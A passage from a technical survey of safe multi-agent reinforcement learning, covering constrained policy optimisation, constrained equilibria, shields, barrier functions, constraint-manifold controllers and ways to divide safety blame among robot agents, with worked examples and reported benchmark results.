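| Two arms that fit a peg into a hole | The peg gets too close to a forbidden area | 30 |

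The baselines were three versions of PPO that ignore cost: IPPO, in which agents learn independently; MAPPO, in which they share a critic; and HAPPO, in which they update in sequence. Gu and colleagues ran every algorithm with five random seeds and published the results as learning curves, without a table of final values.

The two new algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started over budget but soon brought the cost down to zero, or almost zero in the peg task, while the baselines largely violated the constraints. MACPO's cost fell more steadily than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and it beat MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither new algorithm surpassed HAPPO's reward on any task.

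These results are good evidence that the algorithms can train a robot to avoid hazards. They don't show that an adjustable penalty works better than a well-chosen fixed one, because none of the baselines had any penalty. In the peg task, the cost ended near zero even though the budget was 30, so avoiding the forbidden area probably reduced the agents' reward only slightly. The agents are limbs of one robot and share one reward, so no agent could gain by harming another.

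### Larger teams that use only nearby information

In MACPO, the size of a policy network's input usually depends on the number of agents, so a policy trained with three robots can't be used with four. SS-MARL, the method in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, removes this limit with a graph neural network. Each agent perceives obstacles and other agents within a fixed radius and exchanges messages with the agents in range. The network weights the messages by their estimated importance and adds them up, so its output has the same length for any number of neighbours. Repeating the exchange gives each agent information from agents beyond its range. During training, the critics still combine information from the whole team.

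SS-MARL also extends the recovery step to several costs. It gives each cost that is over budget a weight that grows exponentially with the excess, and gives no weight to the others. If an agent exceeds one budget by 1 and another by 2, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73.

The main experiments use a different benchmark, in which agents move to their own goals on a plane while avoiding collisions. The budget is one collision per agent per 100-step episode. InforMARL, one of the comparison methods, also uses neighbours' messages but penalises collisions by a fixed amount. MACPO has access to global information and uses a network with memory. In the versions of SS-MARL and MACPO compared here, all agents share one policy network.

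| Agents | Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes in which all agents reached their goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | SS-MARL | 2,606 | 2.06 | 100% |
| 3 | InforMARL | 2,323 | 3.93 | 98% |
| 3 | MACPO | 1,482 | 7.72 | 87% |
| 6 | SS-MARL | 4,892 | 4.11 | 93% |
| 6 | InforMARL | 3,477 | 11.65 | 52% |
| 6 | MACPO | −588 | 23.52 | 0% |
| 9 | SS-MARL | 3,622 | 7.00 | 3% |
| 9 | InforMARL | −3,161 | 14.03 | 0% |
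| 9 | MACPO | −3,832 | 38.20 | 0% |

The costs appear to be totals over all agents. If so, SS-MARL caused about 0.7 to 0.8 collisions per agent and stayed within the budget, while MACPO caused between 2.6 and 4.2. That is a poor result for an algorithm designed to satisfy constraints at every iteration. However, the paper that reports it proposes a rival method, so MACPO may have been tuned less carefully. The comparison with InforMARL is more informative about the constraint, because InforMARL and SS-MARL communicate in a similar way. InforMARL had about twice as many collisions as SS-MARL, or more.

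With nine agents, SS-MARL almost never got every agent to its goal in time. But a policy trained with three agents and then tested with 96 succeeded in more than 90% of episodes. Those episodes lasted 200 steps instead of 100, so the nine-agent failures may be due partly to the shorter time limit and partly to the difficulty of training nine agents at once. The 96 agents had fewer than five collisions each, which is low for such a large group, but they may still have exceeded the original budget of one.

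Another experiment varied the budget for two agents. The average cost converged to around the limit in each case. With a budget of 6, the agents took shorter and riskier paths than with a budget of 1.

Researchers continue to extend constrained policy optimisation to teams, most recently in *Co2PO* (2026). But SS-MARL, like MACPO, assumes that all agents share one reward.

### When agents have different interests

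When each agent has its own reward, there is no common return to maximise, so researchers usually look for a constrained Nash equilibrium. This is a joint policy that stays within the budgets and in which no agent can increase its own return by changing only its own policy, unless the change breaks a budget.

Such an equilibrium can divide a shared budget very unevenly. Suppose two delivery companies are allowed a combined total of 10 noise complaints a day, and each company can make one more delivery for every complaint it risks. If one company uses 9 complaints and the other uses 1, neither can make more deliveries without breaking the limit, so the 9–1 split is an equilibrium. A 5–5 split is also an equilibrium for the same reason.

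Two players in a **zero-sum game** compete for reward, but they can share responsibility for staying within a cost budget. In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dongsheng Ding and colleagues penalize both players for exceeding the budget. They prove that the total violation over T episodes grows no faster than the square root of T, and that the same holds for regret, which measures how far the players are from equilibrium. The bound on average violation per episode therefore falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many episodes.

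The result covers only games in which each player moves through its own states, which the other player can't affect, so neither can push the other into danger. The rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs must come from a fixed distribution, because no algorithm can keep both regret and violation low when the constraints change arbitrarily. The measure of violation also lets episodes below the budget offset those above it.

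**Potential games** include team games and some games in which agents have their own goals, such as choosing routes through traffic. In these games, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's return. In a team game, the potential is the shared return. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that a joint policy that maximises the potential within the budgets is a constrained Nash equilibrium. This seems to suit the Lagrangian method, since a designer could add a cost penalty to every agent's reward and use an existing algorithm.

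But Alatur and colleagues prove that this can fail. With a single agent, the order of policy and price makes no difference to the best score, a property known as strong duality. They give an example with two agents in which it does matter. The agents share this reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 2 | 4 |

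The cost is 1 if both agents choose B and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.5. If the agents choose independently, they do best when each chooses B with a probability of about 71%. They then choose B together half the time, which meets the budget exactly, and the average reward is about 3.09.

No value of the multiplier leads to this policy. When the multiplier is below 1, "both B" is worth more than 3 even after the penalty, so the best response is to always choose B, at twice the permitted cost. When it is above 1, the best response is to always choose A, for a reward of 3. At exactly 1, the two are equally good, so an algorithm could return the one that exceeds the budget.

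The Lagrangian calculation gives a reward of 3.5, which the agents can't reach within the budget because they have to randomise independently. If they could toss a shared coin and both choose A on heads and B on tails, they would earn 3.5 at a cost of exactly 0.5. This matters for MAPPO-Lagrangian because the example is a team game.

Alatur and colleagues propose an algorithm that does not use Lagrange multipliers for the shared objective. It starts from a joint policy within the budgets. Each agent computes its best policy within the budgets while the others stay fixed, and only the agent with the most to gain switches. This repeats until no agent can gain much by switching. The algorithm provably reaches an approximate equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. In the example, agents that start with "both A" would stay there, because either one would get only 2 by switching alone.

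Learning can also take a very large number of samples. One bound on the number of samples for agents that must explore safely grows with the tenth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 1,024. These agents also have to coordinate their turns, whereas *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) studies agents that update independently.

**Changing policies over time** is another way around the failure of duality. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) treats the game at each value of the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on costs, as a new game without constraints. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of that game, play it for a fixed period, update the multiplier according to the cost they incurred, and repeat. The solution is the whole sequence of policies, which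 Das and colleagues call a nonstationary Nash equilibrium. They prove that the costs along this sequence meet the budgets with probability 1.

We can apply this to the example from Alatur and colleagues, with a starting multiplier of 0.95 and a step size of 0.2, assuming that the agents always find the better equilibrium. They first choose "both B", which costs 1, and the multiplier rises to 1.05. They then choose "both A", which costs 0, and it falls back to 0.95. The changing multiplier replaces the shared coin by making the agents alternate, which gives an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of 0.5.

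The designer therefore can't deploy the latest policy after training and stop updating the price. In the example, that policy would have a cost of either 0 or 1, depending on when training stopped. The agents also need to find a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is computationally hard in general. Das and colleagues leave this to an existing solver and don't analyse the total computation. The agents in their experiment have identical interests, so it provides little evidence about agents whose interests conflict.

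*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to agents that each have their own budgets and multipliers. In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues allow for errors in the model of the environment, but their method is guaranteed to find an exact equilibrium only in some games, and they test it in a grid world. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) studies equilibria in which the agents can coordinate their random choices. Without constraints, such equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, so they are an attractive target in constrained games too.

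### Rare accidents within an average budget

Agents can meet an average cost budget and still have rare, severe accidents. Suppose the budget is again 25, a scrape costs 1, and a serious crash costs 2,000. A policy that causes 30 scrapes in every episode is over budget, but one that causes no scrapes and one serious crash in 100 episodes is within budget because its average cost is 20.

The multiplier barely discourages these crashes. Suppose the algorithm updates it after every 10 episodes, with a step size of 0.01. Ten episodes with one crash have an average cost of 200, so the multiplier rises by 1.75, while ten episodes without a crash lower it by 0.25. If the multiplier starts at zero, it returns to zero after seven updates without a crash. Crashes are about ten updates apart on average, so the multiplier has often returned to zero before the next one. Lowering the budget to 10 would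 still allow a serious crash every 200 episodes.

A stricter rule is an anytime constraint, which requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment of every episode. A single crash, however rare, would rule the policy out. Mcmahan (2025) notes in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* that finding any joint policy that satisfies such a constraint is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Mcmahan's polynomial-time algorithm computes an approximate solution instead.

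## Blocking unsafe actions as they happen

A designer can require the agents to stay safe in every state they visit, instead of limiting the average cost. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest wall. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t.

Designers often enforce such a rule with a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The component has to check more than the next state, because a state can be safe and still make a later accident unavoidable.

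### States from which no action helps

Suppose a robot is driving at 3 m per step towards a wall 2 m away. In each step, it can change its speed by at most 1 m per step. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it moves 2 m in the next step and reaches the wall still needing another 1 m to stop. The margin was positive at the start, but no action could have prevented the crash. From 3 m away, the robot could stop exactly at the wall.

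Li and Azizan call this the feasibility issue. They judge a policy by its worst margin along the whole path, with later margins discounted:

V(s) = minₜ βᵗ⁺¹ h(sₜ)

The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes the calculation converge without changing the sign of V. V is negative exactly when the policy breaks the rule at some point. From 2 m away, the margins are 2, 0 and −1. With β = 0.9, the discounted values are 1.8, 0 and about −0.73, so V is about −0.73. From 3 m away, V is 0.

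The states with V ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set, a region where the policy can keep the system forever. A safety component has to keep the agents inside this region, not just away from the wall.

### Shields

A shield replaces an action when a model says the action could lead to an unsafe state. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea from single-agent learning. One of their examples has two robots, blue and orange, in a corridor of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay. They build the shield in advance and then run it alongside the learning algorithm:

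1. **Specification.** The designer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Here the rule is that the robots never share a cell and never pass through each other.
2. **Abstract model.** The designer supplies a coarse model that covers only what matters for the rule. In the corridor, it tracks the distance between the robots and how each joint action changes it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build such a model for a rescue team.
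3. **Permitted joint actions.** A program solves a game between the environment, which can produce any observation the model allows, and the shield, which picks joint actions. In principle, the program deletes the unsafe states, then every state from which each joint action could lead to a deleted one, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the remaining states, the shield permits only joint actions that are sure to stay among them.
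4. **Replacement.** The shield passes on any permitted joint action. Otherwise it substitutes a permitted one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. If blue stays put and orange tries to move into blue's cell, the shield makes orange stay and gives it a penalty of 1, so that it learns to avoid the move.

The third step deals with the feasibility problem, because it also deletes states that are safe now but lead to certain trouble later.

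ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried penalties alone. Raising the penalty for a collision did not reliably stop independent learners from colliding, and on two of the four maps the agents stopped heading for their targets. They then added the shields to CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents act independently unless they detect a conflict. Two agents trained on each map for 1,000 episodes, and the results below are averages from the evaluation that followed.

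| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the maps, perhaps because it removed actions that had destabilised learning. Safety and task performance therefore need not conflict, at least when collisions interfere with the task.

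The **central shield** checks the whole team's joint action, and the computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents on these maps.

**Factored shields** divide the space instead. On the four maps, each shield guards a block of 3 × 3 cells and checks only the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow the move. Otherwise it takes a default safe action, which here is to stay in place. This works for a robot on the floor or a hovering drone, but not for an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air.

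In two simulated navigation tasks with four agents, too many for a central shield, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other. In the second task, however, shielding also lowered the agents' reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew the borders between shields by hand, while later work on dynamic shields lets the shields split and merge as agents move.

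### Shields for agents that act alone

Central and factored shields need a component that receives several agents' choices before they take effect. In a fully decentralised system, each agent has only its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from these lists must be safe.

In the earlier example of two cars at a junction, the only unsafe joint action is for both to go. If each car may go only when going is safe whatever the other does, both must always wait. They then earn 4 each, although one could safely have gone first for rewards of 10 and 6.

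*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a less cautious method that Melcer, Amato and Tripakis published in 2022. It starts from one joint action that is known to be safe, and adds actions to the agents' lists as long as every combination stays safe. Starting from "car 1 goes, car 2 waits", the method can also let car 1 wait, but it can't let car 2 go in that state, because both cars might then go at once. Starting from the reverse would give car 2 the advantage. The lists can't permit both orders unless the shield also tracks whose turn it is, so a decision made for safety can determine which agent gets the larger reward.

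Agents can have more freedom if they can rely on guarantees about each other's behaviour. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) puts the agents in an order and lets each rely only on guarantees from those earlier in it. This suits a line of cars in which each driver depends on the car in front. The agents can also train in this order, so that those an agent depends on are already trained when it starts learning. But the method doesn't work when two agents depend on each other.

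Adalat and colleagues allow such circular dependence. They give each agent a local obligation and call the full set of obligations a contract. In one of their tasks, two "holders" stand on pressure plates that keep two doors open while a "runner" crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. An ordinary local shield must guard against a holder stepping off at any time, so it keeps the runner away from the doors. Under the contract, each holder must stay on its plate, so the runner can cross.

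A circular argument could easily be invalid, with each agent safe only because it assumes that the others are. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole contract at once, before training. A contract passes if it meets two conditions:

- The obligations together imply the safety rule.
- From the initial state onwards, every agent always has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the obligations.

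If a contract passes, the agents can't break the rule as long as they choose from their lists. Each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it observes. Several contracts may pass, and some lead to more reward than others, so a selection algorithm tries them in turn during training and favours those under which the team has recently done best. It switches contracts only between episodes, because switching mid-episode could invalidate the proof.

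The tests covered six tasks, with two or three learning agents in the standard versions. The search considered up to 12,001 candidate contracts per task and approved between 1 and 390. In three tasks, including a warehouse and the pressure plates, ordinary local shields could not enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with local shields, and almost as much as a shielded team with a central controller.

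The improvement in reward is good evidence that promises allow useful behaviour that cautious shields block. It is weaker evidence of physical safety, because some of the rules concern coordination. In a foraging task, for example, the "unsafe" event is a failed attempt to lift food that needs two agents. The number of possible contracts also grows quickly with the number of agents, and Adalat and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a search that avoids listing them all.

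### Barrier functions

These shields need a finite model, but real robots move through continuous space, so designers often use a barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach danger.

Suppose two robots are 3 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. Let h be the distance minus 1, so h = 2. The designer allows h to fall by at most half at each step:

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ ½ h(sₜ)

Together, the robots may close 1 m in the first step, 0.5 m in the second and 0.25 m in the third. The distance goes from 3 m to 2 m, 1.5 m and 1.25 m, approaching 1 m but never falling below it. If the designer lets h fall by a larger fraction, the robots move faster and brake later.

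The learned policy proposes the actions, and a filter changes them as little as possible. If the robots share the allowance equally, each may advance 0.5 m in the first step. The filter then leaves a proposed advance of 0.3 m unchanged and reduces one of 0.8 m to 0.5 m. With several neighbours and continuous controls, finding the closest permitted action usually means solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step.

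The example assumes that the robots can stop within one step. If each is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², each needs 2 m to stop, so together they would close 4 m, but they have only 2 m to spare. The margin therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a braking distance of v² / 2a to the minimum separation, where v is the speed at which two agents approach each other and a is their combined deceleration when braking. For these robots, that is 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 m.

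Deriving a valid barrier function by hand is difficult when there are many robots among obstacles, so some researchers train a neural network to represent one. In a **graph-based barrier function**, each robot is a node with links to the robots and obstacles within its sensing range. The network computes h from this local graph. Training typically penalises the network when it gives an unsafe state a positive value or a safe state a negative one, and when h falls too fast from one step to the next. The same network can work for any number of robots because each robot uses only its own neighbourhood.

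Guo and colleagues name two examples, GCBF+ and DGPPO. DGPPO combines a discrete-time version of the method with PPO. They report that both perform well in practice, but note that learned policies generally lack a formal guarantee. The barrier condition may hold in every state the training data cover but fail in one they miss.

### Learning the safe region along with the task

Li and Azizan also learn which states are safe, but prove that their basic method converges. Each agent has two policies. The safety policy ignores reward and tries to maximize V. The task policy pursues reward, but takes only actions that leave the safety policies able to keep the team safe. If the team is outside the known safe region, the task policy copies the safety policy.

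Agents update one at a time, as in MACPO. With ten agents and five actions each, an update therefore compares 50 actions per state instead of almost ten million combinations. As the safety policies improve, the known safe region grows, which restricts the task policies less. An agent can always keep its previous action, so its set of permitted actions is never empty.

The task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, which is the same idea as the constrained Nash equilibrium for cost budgets, except that the shared rule applies in every state.

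Changing one agent at a time can miss safe behaviour that needs several agents to change together. Suppose two robots are carrying a sheet of glass and a truck is approaching. They can avoid it only if both step aside, and if one steps aside alone, the glass breaks immediately. Neither robot can improve the outcome by itself, so both may learn to stay put. Li and Azizan accept this limitation in exchange for speed, and treat states whose safety they can't establish as unsafe.

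The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and exact calculations. For larger problems, Li and Azizan developed MADAC, which uses neural networks and replaces the strict limit on actions with a Lagrange multiplier. MADAC therefore does not guarantee that its agents will stay safe in every state.

In tests on HalfCheetah tasks, MADAC earned much more reward than the safe baselines, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and complied with the safety rule at least as well. Algorithms that ignore safety earned even more reward but violated the rule heavily. MADAC builds on a different learning algorithm from the two safe baselines, which may explain part of its advantage in reward.

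### A fixed controller below a learned planner

Guo and colleagues keep the safety layer out of the learning process. Every eight steps, a learned planner gives each agent a nearby target position. A fixed controller then steers the agent there while preventing collisions.

The controller introduces an extra variable μ for each constraint, which should always equal the remaining safety margin. The combinations of state and μ for which this holds form a surface called the **constraint manifold**. The rate at which μ can fall shrinks towards zero as μ does, much like the margin in the barrier example, so μ stays positive. An agent on the surface is therefore safe. At each step, the controller does three things:

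- It cancels any motion that would carry the agent off the surface, including the effect of its neighbours' movements.
- It pulls the agent back if numerical errors have moved it off the surface.
- It carries out the part of the desired action that runs along the surface.

A direct formula gives the result without a quadratic program. Training took an estimated 9.4 hours, compared with about 137 hours for a barrier-function controller that solves one at every step.

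The experiments measured the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole episode and the share that also reached their goals. The table compares the full method with a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, and with that same controller plus the safety layer.

| Task | Simple controller: safe / successful | With the safety layer | With the safety layer and learned planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
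| Spread out over several goals | 32.2% / 32.2% | 97.6% / 49.2% | 99.8% / 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4% / 59.9% | 98.8% / 71.0% | 99.7% / 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3% / 33.1% | 96.9% / 48.2% | 99.7% / 85.8% |
| Reach assigned goals with bicycle steering | 61.0% / 59.2% | 97.2% / 54.7% | 98.6% / 64.7% |
| Fly simplified drones | 74.4% / 40.0% | 99.6% / 42.9% | 99.8% / 93.7% |
| Fly realistic simulated drones | 74.2% / 74.2% | 98.6% / 94.9% | 99.9% / 99.2% |

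Agents also stayed almost entirely safe from the start of training, which is a clear advantage over the Lagrangian method.

The policies were trained with three agents and either three or six obstacles. When Guo and colleagues increased the number of agents or obstacles to as many as 21 on a map of the same size, the safety rate stayed close to 100%. DGPPO and the other learned baselines became much less safe as the map filled up.

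The remaining violation rates are per agent, so they understate how often an episode includes an accident. In the bicycle task, 1.4% of agents became unsafe. If each episode had three agents, as in training, roughly 2% to 4% of episodes included an accident, depending on whether each accident involved two agents or one.

### What the safety layer costs

All these guarantees depend on a model. A shield's proof covers every event that its abstract model allows, but no others. If a robot's wheels slip and it moves two cells where the model allows one, the shield may approve a move that causes a collision. Guo and colleagues' controller requires a model of how each agent responds to its controls, and they consider it less suitable for pushing or carrying objects, which require contact.

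Sensing has to be accurate too. The constraint-manifold proof assumes that an agent knows its neighbours' positions and velocities at every instant. In the experiments, agents estimated these from local observations, adjusted their controls only at fixed intervals, and tracked only their three nearest neighbours or obstacles. An agent moving in two dimensions can satisfy at most two active constraints exactly, so it may be unable to avoid three neighbours or obstacles that close in at once. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to these gaps between the proof and the experiments.

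These methods differ in how much **communication** they need. A central shield needs every agent's proposed action before any agent moves, while a factored shield needs only the proposed actions of agents in its area. Contract shields need no messages during an episode, but the agents must agree beforehand on which contract applies. The constraint-manifold controller needs no communication if the agent can observe its neighbours directly.

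A safety layer can also slow the agents down or stop them. In the barrier example, suppose the two robots meet head-on in a corridor and each must pass the other to reach its goal. After five steps they are 1.06 m apart, and from then on they barely move. The barrier condition never requires either robot to back up, and backing up would take each one further from its goal. This is a **deadlock**, in which every agent is safe but none can make progress.

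This was common in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With the simple controller in the first task, almost every agent that stayed safe also reached a goal. Adding the safety layer tripled the share of agents that stayed safe, but only about half of those reached a goal. In the bicycle task, the safety layer lowered the success rate from 59.2% to 54.7%. Collisions already counted as failures, so some agents that would have arrived safely without the layer must have failed to arrive with it.

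The learned planner solved much of the problem by sending agents along routes where they were less likely to block each other. But it raised the success rate by only one percentage point when each agent had an assigned goal, and about a third of agents still failed the bicycle task. Adalat and colleagues instead made "no train is ever deadlocked" the safety rule for two trains on a single track. Such a rule can keep the trains from blocking each other. But because it only specifies what must never happen, it doesn't require the trains to arrive, and a train that never leaves the station may satisfy it.

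### When other agents do not have the same safety layer

Most of these methods assume that one designer controls every agent. On a public road or in a shared warehouse, some agents may have a different safety layer or none.

A guarantee that relies on agents' promises fails when an agent breaks them. The runner can lose its way back if a holder steps off its plate. At the junction, car 1 is allowed to go only because car 2's list doesn't include going, so the cars can crash if car 2 ignores its list. Brorholt and colleagues' method limits the damage more, because an agent's guarantee depends only on the agents earlier in the order. In a line of cars, a faulty car may still hit the car ahead of it, but that car is still guaranteed to keep its distance from the one in front.

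A shield keeps its guarantee if it permits only actions that are safe whatever outsiders do. A designer can build such a shield by treating outsiders as part of the environment when computing the permitted actions. But the shield must then account for every outsider behavior that the model allows, which may leave the agent with few options besides waiting, or with no safe action at all.

The constraint-manifold controller falls in between. It measures its neighbours' movements and compensates for them, so the mathematics doesn't require a neighbour to run the same controller. But it calculates the braking distance assuming that both agents brake. If one of the two robots from the earlier example keeps coming at 2 m/s, the other has to stop and then reverse until it matches that speed. While it does so, the gap shrinks by 8 m, twice the distance the controller allowed for.

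The first pair of robots, 3 m apart, has a similar problem. If one advances 1.5 m instead of its 0.5 m share, the other must back up 0.5 m to satisfy the barrier condition, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. At best, its safety layer can then guarantee that it won't move any closer, but not that the robots won't collide.

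## Dividing blame and credit among agents

When two robots meet in a corridor, a safety layer can keep them apart by making either one back up, and someone has to decide which. A similar question comes up in training when a team receives one penalty for an accident and the learning algorithm has to determine which agents' actions to change.

### Why a shared signal teaches slowly

Suppose robot A earns a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel and robot B incurs a penalty of 4 for dropping one. In a team game, both receive the combined reward of 6. If that is higher than the team's usual reward, the policy gradient makes both A's delivery and B's drop more likely. According to Du and colleagues, a main reason teams are hard to train is that a shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it.

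The shared signal is still correct on average. Over enough episodes, B drops parcels both when A succeeds and when A fails, so B learns that dropping them lowers the total. But this can take many episodes, because the other robots' results add noise to the total. If each of ten robots adds +1 or −1 at random, the other nine typically shift the total by about 3, compared with a robot's own contribution of 1. With a hundred robots, the others shift it by about 10.

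Shared penalties can also produce conflicting corrections. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing a large package to the right, towards an obstacle. One robot should push upwards while the other two keep pushing right. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, all three change course, and the package may stop moving.

Assigning blame for harm and assigning credit for success are the same problem with the sign reversed. Both require comparing what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Researchers differ mainly over which alternative action to consider and how the other agents would have responded.

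### Splitting one violation among several agents

SafeDiSTL divides a team's safety cost in four steps:

1. **Safety specification.** The designer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurable quantities over time. For the package, the rule is "always stay clear of the obstacles". At each step this gives a margin, which is negative when the team breaks the rule. The episode's safety score is its worst margin.
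2. **Running maximum.** The team pays only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. If the violations at five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, the charges are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. They add up to 0.8, the worst violation.
3. **Sensitivity.** The algorithm works backwards through the simulator to find how strongly a small change in each agent's action would affect the safety score, with the other recorded actions held fixed. This covers delayed effects. It uses a smoothed score, because the exact minimum may depend on a single moment.
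4. **Allocation.** The algorithm divides each charge in proportion to the agents' sensitivities at that step.

With N agents, a charge Δc and sensitivities zᵢ, agent i's cost is

cᵢ = N · Δc · zᵢ / (z₁ + … + z_N)

If the charge is 0.6 and the sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, the three costs are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6, so the division leaves the team's average cost unchanged.

Each agent then learns from the shared reward and its own allocated cost, which is weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier depends on the team's total violation, so a mistake in dividing the blame can't make the team appear to be within budget.

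Because of the running maximum, a second scrape as deep as the first adds no penalty. The sensitivities also ignore direction, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the robot that pushes hardest away from the obstacle may receive the largest penalty. This probably matters less in training than it would in an accident report, because an agent with a large share of the penalty also benefits most when its action reduces the violation, so it still has a reason to push away.

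Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In transport, three agents push a package around one to three obstacles. In navigation, four agents pass through two staggered barriers while staying close enough to communicate. In traffic, six regions control how many vehicles enter a shared core, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles. "Safe success" means the agents reached the goal without ever breaking the rule. The equal-shares version keeps the running maximum but penalizes every agent equally.

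| Task and measure | SafeDiSTL | Equal shares | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO | MAPPO, no safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport, 1 obstacle: safe success | 35.6% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Transport, 2 obstacles: safe success | 16.2% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Transport, 3 obstacles: safe success | 3.5% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Navigation: safe success | 43.9% | 2.6% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
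| Traffic: completed trips, relative to MAPPO | 71% | 79% | 43% | 48% | 100% |
| Traffic: time above the limit, relative to MAPPO | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 100% |

The equal-shares column is the best test of attribution because MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO differ from SafeDiSTL in other ways too. They received a cost at every step instead of a running maximum, and in transport and navigation they trained a separate network for each agent, while SafeDiSTL's agents shared one.

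In transport, dividing the blame made a large difference. With one obstacle, agents with equal shares kept the package clear in 74% of episodes but got it to the goal in only 0.5%. The shared penalty may have mostly taught them to stop pushing. Updating the multiplier differently raised their safe success to 5.6%, still far below the 35.6% reached by dividing the blame. In navigation, the best equal-shares variant reached 12%.

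In traffic, equal shares did about as well as SafeDiSTL, with more completed trips but slightly more time above the limit. Perhaps the six regions influence the core to a similar degree, so an equal division is already close to correct. Attribution seems to matter most when agents need to do different things at the same time.

Even the best transport results are poor. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear in 17% of episodes, compared with 21% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Zheng and colleagues point out that preserving the total cost does not make the update unbiased. Dividing the blame therefore replaces a noisy signal that is right on average with a clearer one that may be biased.

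The method also needs **differentiable dynamics**, meaning a simulator that can compute how a small change in an action alters everything that follows. These derivatives are hard to obtain when objects make and break contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by rerunning the simulation with slightly different actions. In transport, three agents each choose two numbers at each of 500 steps, so testing every number separately would take 3,000 extra runs per episode. The algorithm could skip steps with no charge.

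### Blame for avoidable risk

An agent can strongly influence an accident even when it had no safer option. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) therefore assigns blame to an agent only for risk that a safer choice would have avoided. The agents are cars that must merge onto a motorway among simulated human drivers.

For each action a car could take, a generative model predicts eight possible futures for the car and its neighbours. The risk ρ(a) of an action is the average cost of the two worst futures. The algorithm then builds a safe reference policy by multiplying the current probability of each action by exp(−ρ(a)) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The car's responsibility is the risk of its actual action minus the average risk under the reference policy, or zero if the difference is negative.

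Suppose a car is equally likely to accelerate, which poses a risk of 4 to the car behind, or to hold its speed, which poses a risk of 1. The reference policy holds speed about 95% of the time and has an average risk of about 1.14. A car that accelerates is responsible for the difference, 2.86, while a car that holds its speed is responsible for nothing, even though the car behind is still at some risk. The algorithm sets negative differences to zero for each affected car before adding them up, so making one neighbour safer doesn't offset endangering another. Richens and colleagues' measure of counterfactual harm uses a similar method.

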